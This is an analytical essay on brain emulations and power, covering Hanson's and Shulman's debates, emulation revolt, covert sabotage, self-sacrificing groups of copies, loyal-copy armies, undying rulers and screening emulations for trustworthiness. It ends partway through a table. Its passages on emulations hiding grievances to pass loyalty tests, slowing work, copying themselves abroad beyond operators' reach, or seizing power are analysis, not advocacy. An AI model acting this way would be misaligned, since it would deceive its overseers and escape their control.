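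Caplan himself doubts that the danger would arise, because he expects people to copy the most docile workers they can find. In a shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he writes that humans will stay in charge of politics and business if emulations are psychologically like robots. He writes that if emulations are psychologically like humans, they will soon develop a separate identity and will probably do terrible things to the first humans they meet.

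Hanson rejects the first possibility. In *Caplan Debate Status* he argues that slavery has been rare in history and that docile workers are not especially productive today. He adds that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. Caplan replies that early emulations would have no legal protection, so their creators could choose whom to copy and how to treat the copies. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked well under threat of execution.

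Both of them may expect too much from selection. An emulation willing to work long hours for little money may not be willing to accept any government. Many devoted employees have strong political opinions, and a lender who checks whether an emulation will repay a loan learns little about its politics. Hanson also expects evolution to favour emulations that increase their lineage's wealth over the long term. Such emulations would favour confiscating human property if that ever became safe.

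### Would law reach the emulations?

The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" and wanted elected governments to shape it. He and Hanson debated how they might do so in *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes proposed limits on copying and a maximum working week of 50 hours. He also wanted to require emulations to spend at least 30 per cent of their processing time on their own interests, and to ban employers from using drugs or chips to make workers loyal. He saw these rules as ordinary labour regulation, like the laws that ended serfdom and company towns.

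Hanson replied that emulations could evade these rules without anyone rebelling. In his example, running an emulation costs $1 a year and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. An emulation who wanted to start a business with 10,000 workers would have to pay $1 million a year in lawful wages. He could instead run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies would not report him. To stop this, the authorities might have to inspect every computer able to run an emulation. They would also have to prevent any country from becoming a "free wage zone", which Hanson thought would take global governance. Hughes agreed that global governance would be needed, but thought that cheaper surveillance could make enforcement affordable and that voters should decide how much of it to accept.

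The strength of Hanson's example depends on how much emulations cost. At the first section's estimates, John Smith could hardly afford a single copy, let alone hide the chips it ran on. Governments would find political control easiest while emulations were expensive, and would have to rely more on the emulations' consent as the price fell.

The science fiction writer David Brin, commenting on the debate, expected emulations to think it moral to copy themselves and immoral for the owners of the machines to stop them. If he is right, emulations would resent the limits on copying that the third section favoured as a way to protect elections. Emulations with votes and full legal protection might still accept the limits, as people accept speed limits, but only if they saw that the limits also protected them from rivals with more hardware.

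### Whether humans would be in control

In Hanson's scenario, biological humans might be safe and rich but control nothing. Caplan disagrees, arguing that if subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the world's financial assets and housing, nobody would call them marginalised, even if they never ran a company. He says emulations would "dominate" humans no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. Hanson replied in a comment on the review that people should consider how little control stockholders have over public firms.

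They later debated the word in public. In Caplan's account for Econlib, Hanson seemed to mean only that robots would be the most important part of the economy, and said that tractors already dominate agriculture in that sense. Caplan meant power over other people, which he thought the robots in *The Age of Em* would also have.

Shareholders have power because courts and police enforce their rights. If emulations supplied nearly all the judges, officers and voters, a human's title to land would hold only as far as the emulations chose to enforce it. Hanson accepts something close to this for the time when robots are vastly more capable than people. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living with them to choosing a country to retire in, where retirees have few skills to offer and mainly need the residents to respect their property.

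The comparison between humans and retirees is attractive but incomplete. Retirees can vote in their own country, and the workers who support them expect to grow old too. Humans would have given up most of their political control, and few emulations would expect to become biological humans, though Hanson suggests that retired emulations would be vulnerable in similar ways. The Future of Life Institute summarises Hanson's book as saying that if emulations take over the world, it will be because humans chose the transition. The loss of control would then be voluntary for those who chose it, but not for people who had opposed it or were born later. Hanson's argument therefore gives some reason to expect peace, but very little reason to expect that humans would continue to govern.

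### The threat of sabotage

A group too weak to take power might still do enough damage to outweigh the benefits of excluding it. Roger Dearnaley raises this possibility in the comments under *3. Uploading*, in reply to a commenter who pointed out that slaves or nearly powerless people were the majority in many past societies. He argues that sabotage becomes more effective as technology grows more complex. On this view, an advanced society needs equality for safety as well as justice, because even a small number of angry people with the skill to do massive harm would be too dangerous.

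The commenter liked the argument but doubted that it applied to emulations, since "troublemakers can just be powered down, or at least copied less often". The exchange continued, but Dearnaley did not answer this objection.

The reply is strong when the operator knows which emulations are causing trouble, because it can pause them instantly, whereas human saboteurs have to be found and arrested. But an emulation that managed part of a power grid might do its damage before anyone noticed, and pausing it afterwards would not restore the power. The operator might also fail to pause it, through carelessness or because they shared its aims. If the emulation had already sent a copy abroad, the local authorities could not switch the copy off.

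Copying troublemakers less often would also reward concealment. If an employer makes more copies of engineers who seem content, it will multiply both those who are content and those who are good at seeming so. Resetting emulations may only delay the problem. If a month of unpaid work makes DigiDave angry, an emulation restarted from last month's state will probably be just as angry in another month. A thousand copies with the same grievance might reach the same conclusion in the same week, while their employer still thinks of each as an isolated case.

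An operator could avoid some of this by giving emulations no access to anything important. That would protect the power grid but waste much of the skill that made the emulations worth running. Dearnaley's argument is therefore more persuasive for skilled emulations in positions of trust than for those doing isolated tasks under constant observation.

### When subjected groups have revolted

Researchers who study rebellion disagree about how much grievances contribute to it. In a 2003 study of civil wars since 1945, James Fearon and David Laitin found that poverty, weak governments and rough terrain predicted war better than ethnic or religious divisions. They concluded that opportunity matters more than grievance, which many groups have without rebelling. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min (2010) examined ethnic groups' access to government between 1946 and 2005. Groups were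 more likely to start a conflict if they were excluded from power, and especially if they had recently lost it. Conflict was also more likely when a group was better able to mobilise and had fought before.

The finding about recent loss of power applies most directly to emulations. DigiDave remembers voting, owning a house and being able to sue. If he woke without any of these rights, he would resemble a group that had just lost power more than one that had never had it.

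The historian Eugene Genovese argued in *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979) that slave revolts in the Americas were more likely where owners were absent and knew little about the people they enslaved, where estates were large and enslaved people greatly outnumbered their masters, and where many of the enslaved had been born free in Africa. He also listed a divided ruling class, enslaved communities that could produce their own leaders, and somewhere for runaways to go. Most of these conditions held in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, where enslaved people outnumbered whites by more than ten to one and the revolt of 1791 led to an independent Haiti.

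Hanson's economy could meet many of the same conditions if emulations had no rights. Customers would never see the people who did their work, a single data centre might hold thousands of copies, and every emulation would remember a free life. Computers in another country could provide the refuge.

Operators could pause emulations or restore them to an earlier state, which no slaveholder could do to enslaved people. Enslaved people could also meet at night out of their masters' hearing, whereas emulations would have to talk through machines that someone else controlled. These differences would make open revolt harder, but they would do less to prevent the quieter resistance that James C. Scott described among Malaysian villagers in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), such as working slowly, pilfering and pretending not to understand. An operator who saw only finished work could not easily tell whether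 an emulation was reluctant or badly scanned.

Peter Turchin, who studies long-run patterns of political instability, gives education a larger role. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* he argues that a surplus of young people with advanced degrees was the main force behind revolutions from 1848 to the Arab Spring of 2011, because educated people can organise. Turchin's rebels had failed to get positions they expected. Emulations selected for low expectations might not feel that disappointment, even though a society full of highly trained emulations on subsistence wages sounds like an extreme case of such a surplus. Human lawyers who lost their jobs to emulations would feel it, so on Turchin's theory the first revolt in Hanson's economy might come from humans.

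### Motive against means

A government that feared resistance from emulations could try to remove the motive by granting them rights. Guive Assadi, of the AI company Mechanize, argues in an interview with Filan (2026), *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, that AI systems with property would be more reluctant to revolt because they would have something to lose. The argument is stronger for emulations, because a faithful copy of a human being would care about keeping its savings, while AI systems might not.

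Some rights would give emulations more power to resist than others. Protection from torture would remove a grievance and give an emulation almost no new power. Protection from deletion would add little more if the authorities could still pause an emulation after a hearing. The effect of property rights is less clear, because savings would give an emulation something to lose but could also pay for hardware abroad. The right to own and operate the machine it runs on would add the most power, because the operator could no longer switch the emulation off, but it would also remove the most serious grievance.

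Emulations would have little reason to believe a promise to grant them such rights once they had proved themselves loyal. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that European elites faced the same problem in the nineteenth century. Elites could offer the poor higher spending to prevent a revolution, but could cancel it once the danger had passed. Extending the vote was more credible because it was harder to reverse. If the same is true of emulations, the concessions that most reduce the motive for revolt will be those that transfer real power, which humans could not safely take back. That is a good reason to grant protections and a limited vote while emulations are few, slow and expensive to run. A mistake would do the least harm then, and the offer would not look like surrender.

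## Groups of copies and the concentration of power

Rights give emulations a reason to keep the peace only if they care what happens to them as individuals. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour emulations that do not care about this. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. In an Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he compared such groups to social insects such as honeybees, which die when they sting a mammal while the hive survives.

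Selin Kesebir (2019), in *Psychological and Sociological Pre-Adaptations of Humans to the Transition to Superorganisms*, lists five properties that make a human group resemble a superorganism: its members communicate, act as one, have little inherited variation, share a common fate and settle conflicts of interest in the group's favour. Copies of one emulation would have no inherited variation. Whether they settled conflicts in the group's favour would depend on how much each copy wanted to keep existing.

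### Copies that accept deletion

People do their best work only some of the time, because they get tired or bored. An operator could save DigiDave's state at regular intervals, find the state in which he worked best, and start a copy from it whenever a short task came up. When the copy finished, the operator would delete it and reuse its chips for a new one. For a longer task, a copy would first read the relevant papers, and the operator would then save its state and use that as the starting point for the rest of the work. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

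At the first section's central estimate of $40,000 an hour, an emulation that runs around the clock but works eight hours a day costs $120,000 per hour of work. A copy that exists only while it works costs $40,000 per hour of work and is never tired.

A group that accepted deletion could also improve itself by experiment. It could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best pupil as the template for the next generation and delete the others. It could alter copies' software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery, though this would leave most copies impaired or mentally ill. Some improvements would work only on the brain the group had tested, so outsiders could not simply adopt them and the group's lead would grow.

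All copies of one saved state begin with the same loyalties, so the group can also judge whether to trust them by testing a few. Shulman proposes psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running program. Experience might later change a copy's values, so the group would delete each copy after a limited time and start another from the tested state. OpenMind, the company in Bradley and Saad's story, does much of this to Emma by force. Members of a superorganism would agree to it, so the group could give them weapons or passwords without fearing that they would use these to escape.

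Some people alive today may already have suitable values. Someone who shares Parfit's view of survival might not much mind deletion. Shulman also suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, if other copies could take up her projects. Such people may be rare, but an operator needs to find only one, who can then be copied.

### Competition between firms and between states

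In Hanson's emulation economy, wages fall to roughly the cost of hardware. Shulman adds that even a modest advantage would then be decisive, because the more productive group could outbid other emulations for the computers they need to stay alive. Superorganisms would also profit more easily from their own improvements. Without relying on patents or courts, their members could keep their numbers low so that copying did not drive down their wages, and spend the profits on further experiments.

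A government could ban these practices. However, Shulman assumes that an emulation economy might double within weeks, so a country that allowed superorganisms could soon overpower one that banned them. The country with the ban would have to drop it or accept the other's dominance. An economy of emulations that cost $40,000 an hour could hardly grow that fast, so at first governments would probably have more time to negotiate.

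Shulman also imagines a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. The one that strikes first will destroy the other, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. If they are individuals who value their own lives, attacking gives each of them a 90 per cent chance of death. A superorganism would lose 90 per cent of its copies and replace them as it built new hardware with the spoils of war. Shulman writes that this would be no worse for it than the everyday deletion of copies.

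The example assumes that hardware is easy to replace. At the first section's lowest estimate of 10,000 chips per emulation, a superorganism that lost 900,000 copies would need nine billion chips to run them again. An enemy could therefore still deter it by threatening its chip factories and stored states. The example also leaves out biological humans, who would have no stored states. Those living in the attacking country would face the same 90 per cent risk, but this would make the superorganism hesitate only if its shared aims included their welfare.

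### Hanson's objections

Robin Hanson replied in October 2011 with *Shulman On Superorgs*. He grants that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that shared values are an easy way to achieve it. He infers that sharing values gets harder as groups grow, because an animal's brain has more unified values than its family or species, and a firm more than a nation. Even if emulations made sharing values somewhat easier, he would expect somewhat larger loyal groups, not one that covered the world.

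He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system can store using almost no resources. But nobody knows whether values can be separated from the rest of a mind. If they cannot, copies that adapt to different work may also come to want different things, and detecting and correcting those differences could take a lot of resources.

A group could avoid the problem by allowing only brief copies of one central emulation, but Hanson objects that it would then innovate much less. If one copy of DigiDave spends years on tax law and another on chip design, there may be no way to merge them into a single mind with both skills. A group that insists on a single version has to use a generalist who is worse at each job than a specialist would be. Hanson also thinks that, since evolution and culture have long shaped humans to work in loyal teams, making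 them even more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

He also argues that property, contracts and trade can achieve most of what Shulman wants from self-sacrifice. Farmers who could not grow enough food have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers have replaced them without any devotion to a common cause. Similarly, an emulation that had agreed to stop when it could no longer pay would free its hardware for a more productive one. Superorganisms would need property law anyway to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of other people, and applying it among copies of the same person would cost little more.

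Hanson concedes that workers in the same line of work would probably all be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and that they would find it easier to agree. A commenter on his post adds, in Shulman's favour, that emulations would form a good superorganism if each valued a particular chain of command above its own life, even if they disagreed about everything else. Perfect agreement would not make a good superorganism out of emulations that all believed the individual was paramount. If the commenter is right, the group has to preserve only its loyalty to the chain of command, which should be easier than preserving all its attitudes.

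### What loyalty would cost in different jobs

Hanson and Shulman mainly disagree about the cost of keeping copies' values aligned as they specialise. Saving copies after training would reduce that cost. A group could train one copy of DigiDave as a tax lawyer and another as an electrician, save both, and test each for loyalty once, however many copies it then made of them. The cost would depend on the number of different jobs and how often they required new training.

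Suppose a thorough test takes 1,000 hours of running time, which would cost $40 million at the first section's central estimate. An economy with 10,000 specialised jobs, whose workers are retrained every year, would spend $400 billion a year on tests. A force of a million identical guards would need only one test, at $40 million. The numbers of hours and jobs are invented, but they show why Hanson's objection is stronger for an economy than for an army. Guard duty changes slowly and requires little innovation, and by Hanson's own reasoning the guards would all be copies of one well-trained guard.

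If emulations existed, researchers could settle some of this by experiment. They could give copies of one emulation different jobs for a subjective year, then see whether the copies still made the same choices when their interests conflicted with the group's. They could also try to change an emulation's skills without changing its values. Both experiments would raise the same ethical problems as Emma's case.

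Until then, the evidence comes from ordinary people. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied students at Bennington College in Vermont, many of whom arrived from conservative families and became liberals. Later studies found that most still held liberal views decades later. A new environment can apparently change young adults' politics within a few years, and the change can last. This suggests that a copy would not drift much in a week, but might during several years of training.

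Uniformity would also make a superorganism easier to subvert. A bribe or a lie that worked on one copy would probably work on all of them, and resetting the copies would erase anything they had learned from it. An enemy who stole the saved state could try thousands of approaches on it in private until one worked. Human armies are harder to turn with a single trick because soldiers differ from one another.

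### Ruling through loyal copies

A few people with loyal copies at their command could rule everyone else, human or emulated. Most of humanity could therefore lose control of emulations without any emulation revolting, since the copies would be doing as they were told.

Rulers have so far depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to obey. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In a force of copies of one tested officer, no unit would be more reluctant than the others. Shulman writes that a government could copy a saved state billions of times to staff its army, bureaucracy and police, and replace each copy after a short period of work. There might be a copy to watch each resident outside the group.

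In a country of ten million people, that much surveillance would cost $400 billion an hour at the first section's central estimate. However, a ruler might begin by putting copies in only the most important posts. Three hundred copies commanding regiments, prisons and broadcasters would cost about $105 billion a year, which a large state could afford. Human soldiers could still refuse the copies' orders, so the ruler's control would be secure only if machines also did much of the soldiers' work.

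In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky suggests that powerful people could make copies of themselves for monitoring and enforcement. That might be a mistake, because copies of a ruler who wants above all to be in charge would all want the same thing, and only one of them could have it. Such a ruler would be safer copying a devoted bodyguard.

The same loyalty could protect a free society. Shulman's examples include enforcing a liberal democratic constitution, banning weapons of mass destruction and policing experiments on emulations. If the tested officer would arrest a president who cancelled an election, so would every copy. But an officer whom the operator constantly resets to a saved state cannot learn how courts have since reinterpreted the constitution, so someone would have to keep updating the saved file. Whoever controlled that file could substitute a different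 officer during a routine replacement and change the whole force's loyalties overnight, with fewer accomplices than most human coups have needed.

A legislature that relied on a force of a million copies of one officer would have to control the emulation's stored state as carefully as it controls nuclear weapons. It would also have to screen the original candidate for trustworthiness and decide whether the copies could vote.

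### Inspectors who forget

Shulman also proposes using copies to enforce treaties. Two hostile states might both want to ban a dangerous technology but refuse to admit foreign inspectors for fear of spies. This fear is reasonable, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their agents had worked undercover on the United Nations teams that inspected Iraqi weapons.

In his scheme, each government consists of copies from its own superorganism, and both supply members for a joint inspection team. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering. All members can examine the same sensory feeds, and each has an independent way to alert the world to a violation, so neither side can silence the team. Their messages must be public and too short to hide a code. The team also returns regularly to saved states, so the inspectors could tell the world that a country had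 built a banned laboratory and then forget the layout of the air base next door.

The states would still have to trust the hardware, since the country that made the chips could have hidden a way to read the feeds. The scheme may also depend less on superorganisms than Shulman suggests, because many ordinary emulations might agree to forget a day's work for good pay. That would be the kind of contract Hanson has in mind, but each government would also want an inspector the other side could not bribe.

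Shulman imagines extending such teams until they monitor everyone in the world. The result would be a singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. Shulman considers this because unrestrained competition could force groups to adopt alterations that raise output but also increase the risk of insanity or changed values. Over time, the emulation population might lose everything earlier generations cared about. A singleton could prevent this, but if its own values were bad, nobody would be left to oppose it.

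### Rulers who do not die

In a 2005 Econlib summary of his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", Bryan Caplan notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that China moved towards a market economy after Mao's. Totalitarian rule might therefore last much longer if technology solved the problem of succession. A ruler who ran as an emulation would not age, and after an assassination his staff could restart him from a stored state.

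Most dictatorships already survive the death of a dictator. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. According to *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), the regime was still intact through the following year in 87 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence against Caplan than it seems, because the Soviet Communist Party also stayed in power after Stalin died, yet his death changed how it ruled.

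Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report Caplan's estimate that an undying Stalin would have an 80 per cent chance of still ruling Russia. Their guest, Anders Sandberg, disagrees. In his statistical model of past leaders, authoritarian rulers who did not age would have stayed in power only about four years longer on average, on top of the usual twelve or so. Most lose power to ambitious people in their own circle rather than to old age. This suggests that longer lives alone would not keep rulers in power much longer. But a ruler with loyal copies could replace those ambitious people with them, which would remove the main threat to rulers in Sandberg's data.

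Democracies already replace their leaders regularly, even those who stay healthy. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, which he attributes to this turnover. For emulations, a term limit would have to cover every copy of the same person. Otherwise, copies of one president could succeed each other indefinitely.

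The forum post *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* argues that dynasties are unlikely to last, because heredity soon produces heirs unlike the founder. It makes an exception for artificial rulers that hardly evolve or learn. An emulated ruler who regularly reset himself to a saved copy would come close to that exception, but he would also forget what he had learned from his mistakes. If he kept his memories, his values might change over the centuries.

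Karnofsky thinks a society of digital people could stay the same for billions of years. Its government could keep several copies of anything important and use them to reverse any change, or run people in a virtual world that reset whenever a key feature changed. He is far from confident about this, and thinks competition between societies is the most likely remaining source of change. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate foreign rivals, internal resistance and social change, which is "a tall order".

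A worldwide version of Shulman's inspection treaty would make part of that easier, because it would leave no rival outside the system. For the same reason, Caplan regards movement towards world government as the great political danger. A right to withdraw would keep outside competition possible, but would also let a state leave and prepare for war.

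## Whether human origin makes an emulation trustworthy

A government that staffed its army with copies of one officer would depend entirely on that officer's character. Some people who worry about advanced AI would still prefer this to relying on a powerful mind that engineers had built from scratch, because the officer was originally human. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk Anna Salamon gave on behalf of herself and Shulman, the two call emulations a "relatively known quantity" compared with AI systems and say that "they have our values".

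Their reasoning starts from how much goals can vary between minds. Values already differ starkly between animal species, and possible AI goals seem to vary much more widely. An intelligent system rearranges the world to suit its goals, and most large rearrangements would kill us. An emulation would start with goals of a kind people understand, so society could prepare many safeguards before the technology arrived.

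The talk uses an arms race to illustrate the possible benefit. By its account, the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. Suppose a country with the same lead in an AI race built emulations first and ran them at a thousand times human speed. Its emulated researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work out how to make AI safe before the rival caught up. At five times human speed, the ceiling given in the first section, they would have only 20 subjective years, which would still be useful.

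Salamon was more cautious than the slogan suggests. She added "maybe" to her remark that emulations would care about humans, and showed a picture of marching soldiers to illustrate the downsides of human values. For human origin to justify trusting an emulation with great power, four things have to be true:

1. The emulation is a faithful copy of the original.
2. It therefore has the original's values.
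3. Those values are good enough for someone with unusual power.
4. They survive copying, high speed, isolation and editing.

### Friends who knew the original

Almost all the evidence that an emulation is trustworthy would be about the original person. Dave's friends might have known him for 30 years and seen him return a lost wallet, but their testimony wouldn't apply to DigiDave if he were a poor copy.

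According to the 2026 LessWrong analysis whose cost estimates appear in the first section, poor copies are quite likely. The brain's fast signalling seems robust, since patients who lose a lot of tissue through injury or surgery can still think and speak. The slower rules by which connections change are more vulnerable, and small errors in them could alter character much as long-term medication does. The author suspects that uploading someone could produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane", and that faulty rules might even push an emulation into states that no living brain can enter.

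Such a change can be narrow, as the side effects of some drugs show. Dopamine agonists treat Parkinson's disease by imitating dopamine, one of the brain's chemical signals. In a 2010 study of about 3,000 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found that 17 per cent of those taking these drugs had a problem such as compulsive gambling or shopping, compared with 7 per cent of the other patients. Someone with this side effect keeps his memories and his way of speaking, and his family may not notice the problem until he has lost a lot of money. An emulation whose simulated dopamine was slightly too strong might similarly pass every memory test but be a bad choice to run a treasury.

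Most patients on the drugs had no such problem, and some errors might even make an emulation calmer or kinder than its original. But its builders would need to check how any errors had affected it. The obvious way is to give Dave and DigiDave the same decisions for several months and compare their choices, but that is impossible if the scan destroyed Dave's brain.

### Human desires and other people's

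Roger Dearnaley argues in *3. Uploading* that even a perfect copy of a human mind would not be aligned with human beings, meaning that it would not reliably act for their good. Having human desires is different from caring about other people's desires, which he observes is unusual enough among humans to have a special name, "love". Stalin, for example, had human desires, but they did little good for the citizens of Russia. Dearnaley adds that people would never have needed locks or police if they were aligned with one another.

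He accepts that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, which makes them much less dangerous than a "paperclip maximiser", the imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. But he thinks a mind would need to have no self-interest at all to be safe with absolute power, and even very good parents fall short of that. He also rejects the hope that an emulated dictator would settle for virtual palaces and virtual servants, because dictators also want security, admiration and obedience, and rarely give up power once they live in luxury.

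This standard is far higher than most positions require. Voters trust judges and presidents who have selfish desires, because courts, elections and newspapers limit what they can do. Dearnaley's argument is therefore strong against giving an emulation power that nobody could take back, but weak against employing one in an ordinary job such as accounting.

Copying also changes whom a selfish value benefits. If Dave cares mostly about his own comfort, a perfect copy, DigiDave, will care mostly about its own. DigiDave would have inherited Dave's values in one sense, but Dave could not rely on it to look after him.

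### Agreement in ordinary cases

Unselfish people might still want very different things if they had enough power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that human value is fragile, so a powerful AI whose goals were only slightly wrong could create a future with almost nothing of worth in it. In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) asks why the same argument would not apply to the differences between people.

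Moral systems mostly agree about familiar cases. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of individual rights all say that stealing from the poor is wrong, partly because people developed these systems to fit the same intuitions. But someone with enormous power could choose outcomes far outside those familiar cases, where the systems no longer agree. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to preventing suffering, could give to the same charities. With enormous power, the first might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

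One reply is that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis", and notes that some of his friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky would consider worthless. However, he thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, both in not killing everyone and in making the future a good place to live. He also warns against focusing on what each person would do as ruler of the universe.

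The warning seems right for early emulations, which would be slow, few and far from having the power to rule. His argument matters more for plans to create a worldwide authority made up of copies of one person, since that person's moral opinions could determine what happens in cases nobody has yet had to consider.

In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, headed *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, one commenter objects that if adding people with different values made us worse off, population growth would be bad for us, and it usually isn't, because people who want different things can trade. Another answers that people also share important concerns (almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere) and mostly care about each other for their own sake. This commenter thinks that about 1 per cent of people don't care about others in this way, and that a society in which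 90 per cent didn't would be terrible.

An emulation would not breathe, so it would want to keep the oxygen only if it cared about people who do, or needed them for something. The first commenter doubts that such care explains much of how people behave, since bakers sell bread to make money and even a completely selfish person usually obeys the law because fraud is risky. The two commenters would agree about how a baker would behave, but not about how an emulation that controlled the police would. Such an emulation would have no reason to stay honest if people are honest because they fear punishment, but it might stay honest if they are honest because they care about others.

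### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tested what people do with power when nobody can punish them, though on a small scale. For *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and appointed 162 of them as leaders. Each leader made one anonymous decision about real money. By default, the leader received 220 points and each follower 190. The leader could give up 10 points so that everyone received 210, or take 50 extra points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. The experimenters counted having more followers or more options as having more power.

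In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the design at another European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. The table shows how many leaders took extra points for themselves and left their followers with fewer. The first results column gives estimates from a statistical model, and the second gives shares calculated from the published counts.

| Leader's power | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
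|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 78% | 47% |

In both experiments, leaders with the fourth option acted more selfishly. But that option tripled the reward for selfishness, so the result may show only that more people give in to a larger temptation. The effect of extra followers appeared only in the Swiss experiment. There, when a leader took 50 points, a single follower lost 60 but three followers lost only 20 each, and leaders may have minded the smaller losses less. In the repeat, the effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included leaders from very small sessions, who might have been able to identify their followers.

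In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked participants what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option. They then had 168 leaders make 15 decisions each, giving 72 of them two more followers after the fifth decision and a still more selfish option after the tenth. Among leaders who had rejected selfishness beforehand, 19 per cent of those given this extra power never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 47 per cent of those without it.

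Most of the change came in the last five rounds, when the possible reward was largest, so temptation is again part of the explanation. This matters little when choosing an emulation for high office, because great power usually brings great temptations. More worryingly, leaders who scored well on an honesty questionnaire behaved less selfishly at first, but the experimenters found no sign that honesty protected them from the effect of gaining power.

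The effect of power was strongest in leaders with high testosterone. In a study of 206 people, described by PsyPost, Mead et al. (2018) similarly found that those with high testosterone for their sex tended to become more narcissistic and corrupt when they gained power. Both studies compared people with different natural levels, so neither shows that changing someone's level, for example by turning down an emulation's simulated testosterone, would change their conduct.

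The wider literature on power has a mixed record. Giurge and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments asked volunteers to remember having power or to play a manager, so the volunteers might have guessed what was expected. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* repeated a 2009 experiment, using 295 participants instead of the original 113. It did not reproduce the original effects on behaviour, and found weaker effects on stereotyping.

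Science Focus' *Here's how the powerful lose touch with reality, according to neuroscience* recounts seven famous Berkeley experiments that linked power and high status to lying in negotiations, cheating at a game and taking sweets from a jar. Jung (2023) repeated the field studies among them in a preregistered replication and did not get the original results, but cautions that this does not refute the general claim.

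An economic experiment by Ernst Fehr and colleagues, which has held up better, found that people often kept control of a decision even when they would have earned more by handing it over. FORRT's *The Lure of Authority*, an entry in a database of replications, records a successful repeat in 2016. The finding is a reason to doubt that an emulation lent emergency powers would give them back voluntarily.

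Reviews that pool many studies also reach different conclusions. *Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior* (2023) combined 132 samples and found that power was associated with more unethical behaviour and status, meaning the respect of others, with less. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, examined whether power makes people less helpful. One of their analyses, covering 105 results, found a negligible average effect of −0.09 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) reports that power can make people more helpful.

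Experiments by Lamprinakos and colleagues suggest one reason for the disagreement. Participants first wrote thoughts for or against cheating. Feeling powerful then increased cheating among those who had written in favor of it and reduced it among those who had written against it, apparently because power made people more confident in what they were already thinking.

The studies suggest that power makes some people behave worse, and that it is hard to predict which ones. Experiments in which students share out less than $100 in an afternoon are a poor guide to how an emulation would behave if it commanded a police force for decades, but a government has no better reason to assume that power would not make the emulation behave worse.

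### Choosing one person in a thousand

A careful government would screen its candidates. Suppose it has 1,000, of whom 10 would abuse great power. Its test catches nine of those 10 but wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the other 990. About 941 people pass, and one of them is dangerous. Screening has therefore cut the risk of picking a dangerous person at random from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. Dearnaley puts the share of sociopaths and psychopaths at a few per cent. If 30 of the 1,000 candidates would abuse power, the risk after the same test would be about 1 in 310. If the test caught only half of those 30, the risk would be about 1 in 60. Bendahan and colleagues note that people who are already corrupt may be the ones who seek power, so a pool of volunteers could be worse than average. Their finding about honesty suggests that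 a test of how people behave without power would miss some of those who would abuse it.

Emulation does make better tests possible. Salamon and Shulman point out that an operator could repeatedly restart the same person from the beginning and place the copies in carefully designed roles. But a good liar who fooled the examiners once would probably fool them on every restart, so they would learn little more from repeating one test than from running it once. They would need many different situations, including some in which DigiDave believed he had real power. Making him believe that would require the kind of deception that Bradley and Saad count among the wrongs done to Emma.

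The government then has to decide how many people to copy. The table is for a government with a million posts to fill, assuming that each person it selects has a 1 in 940 chance of being dangerous and that copies of the same person always behave alike.

| Who fills the posts | Number of dangerous officers | Chance of having any | Chance that they are a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million different people | About 1,060 | Almost certain | Practically zero |
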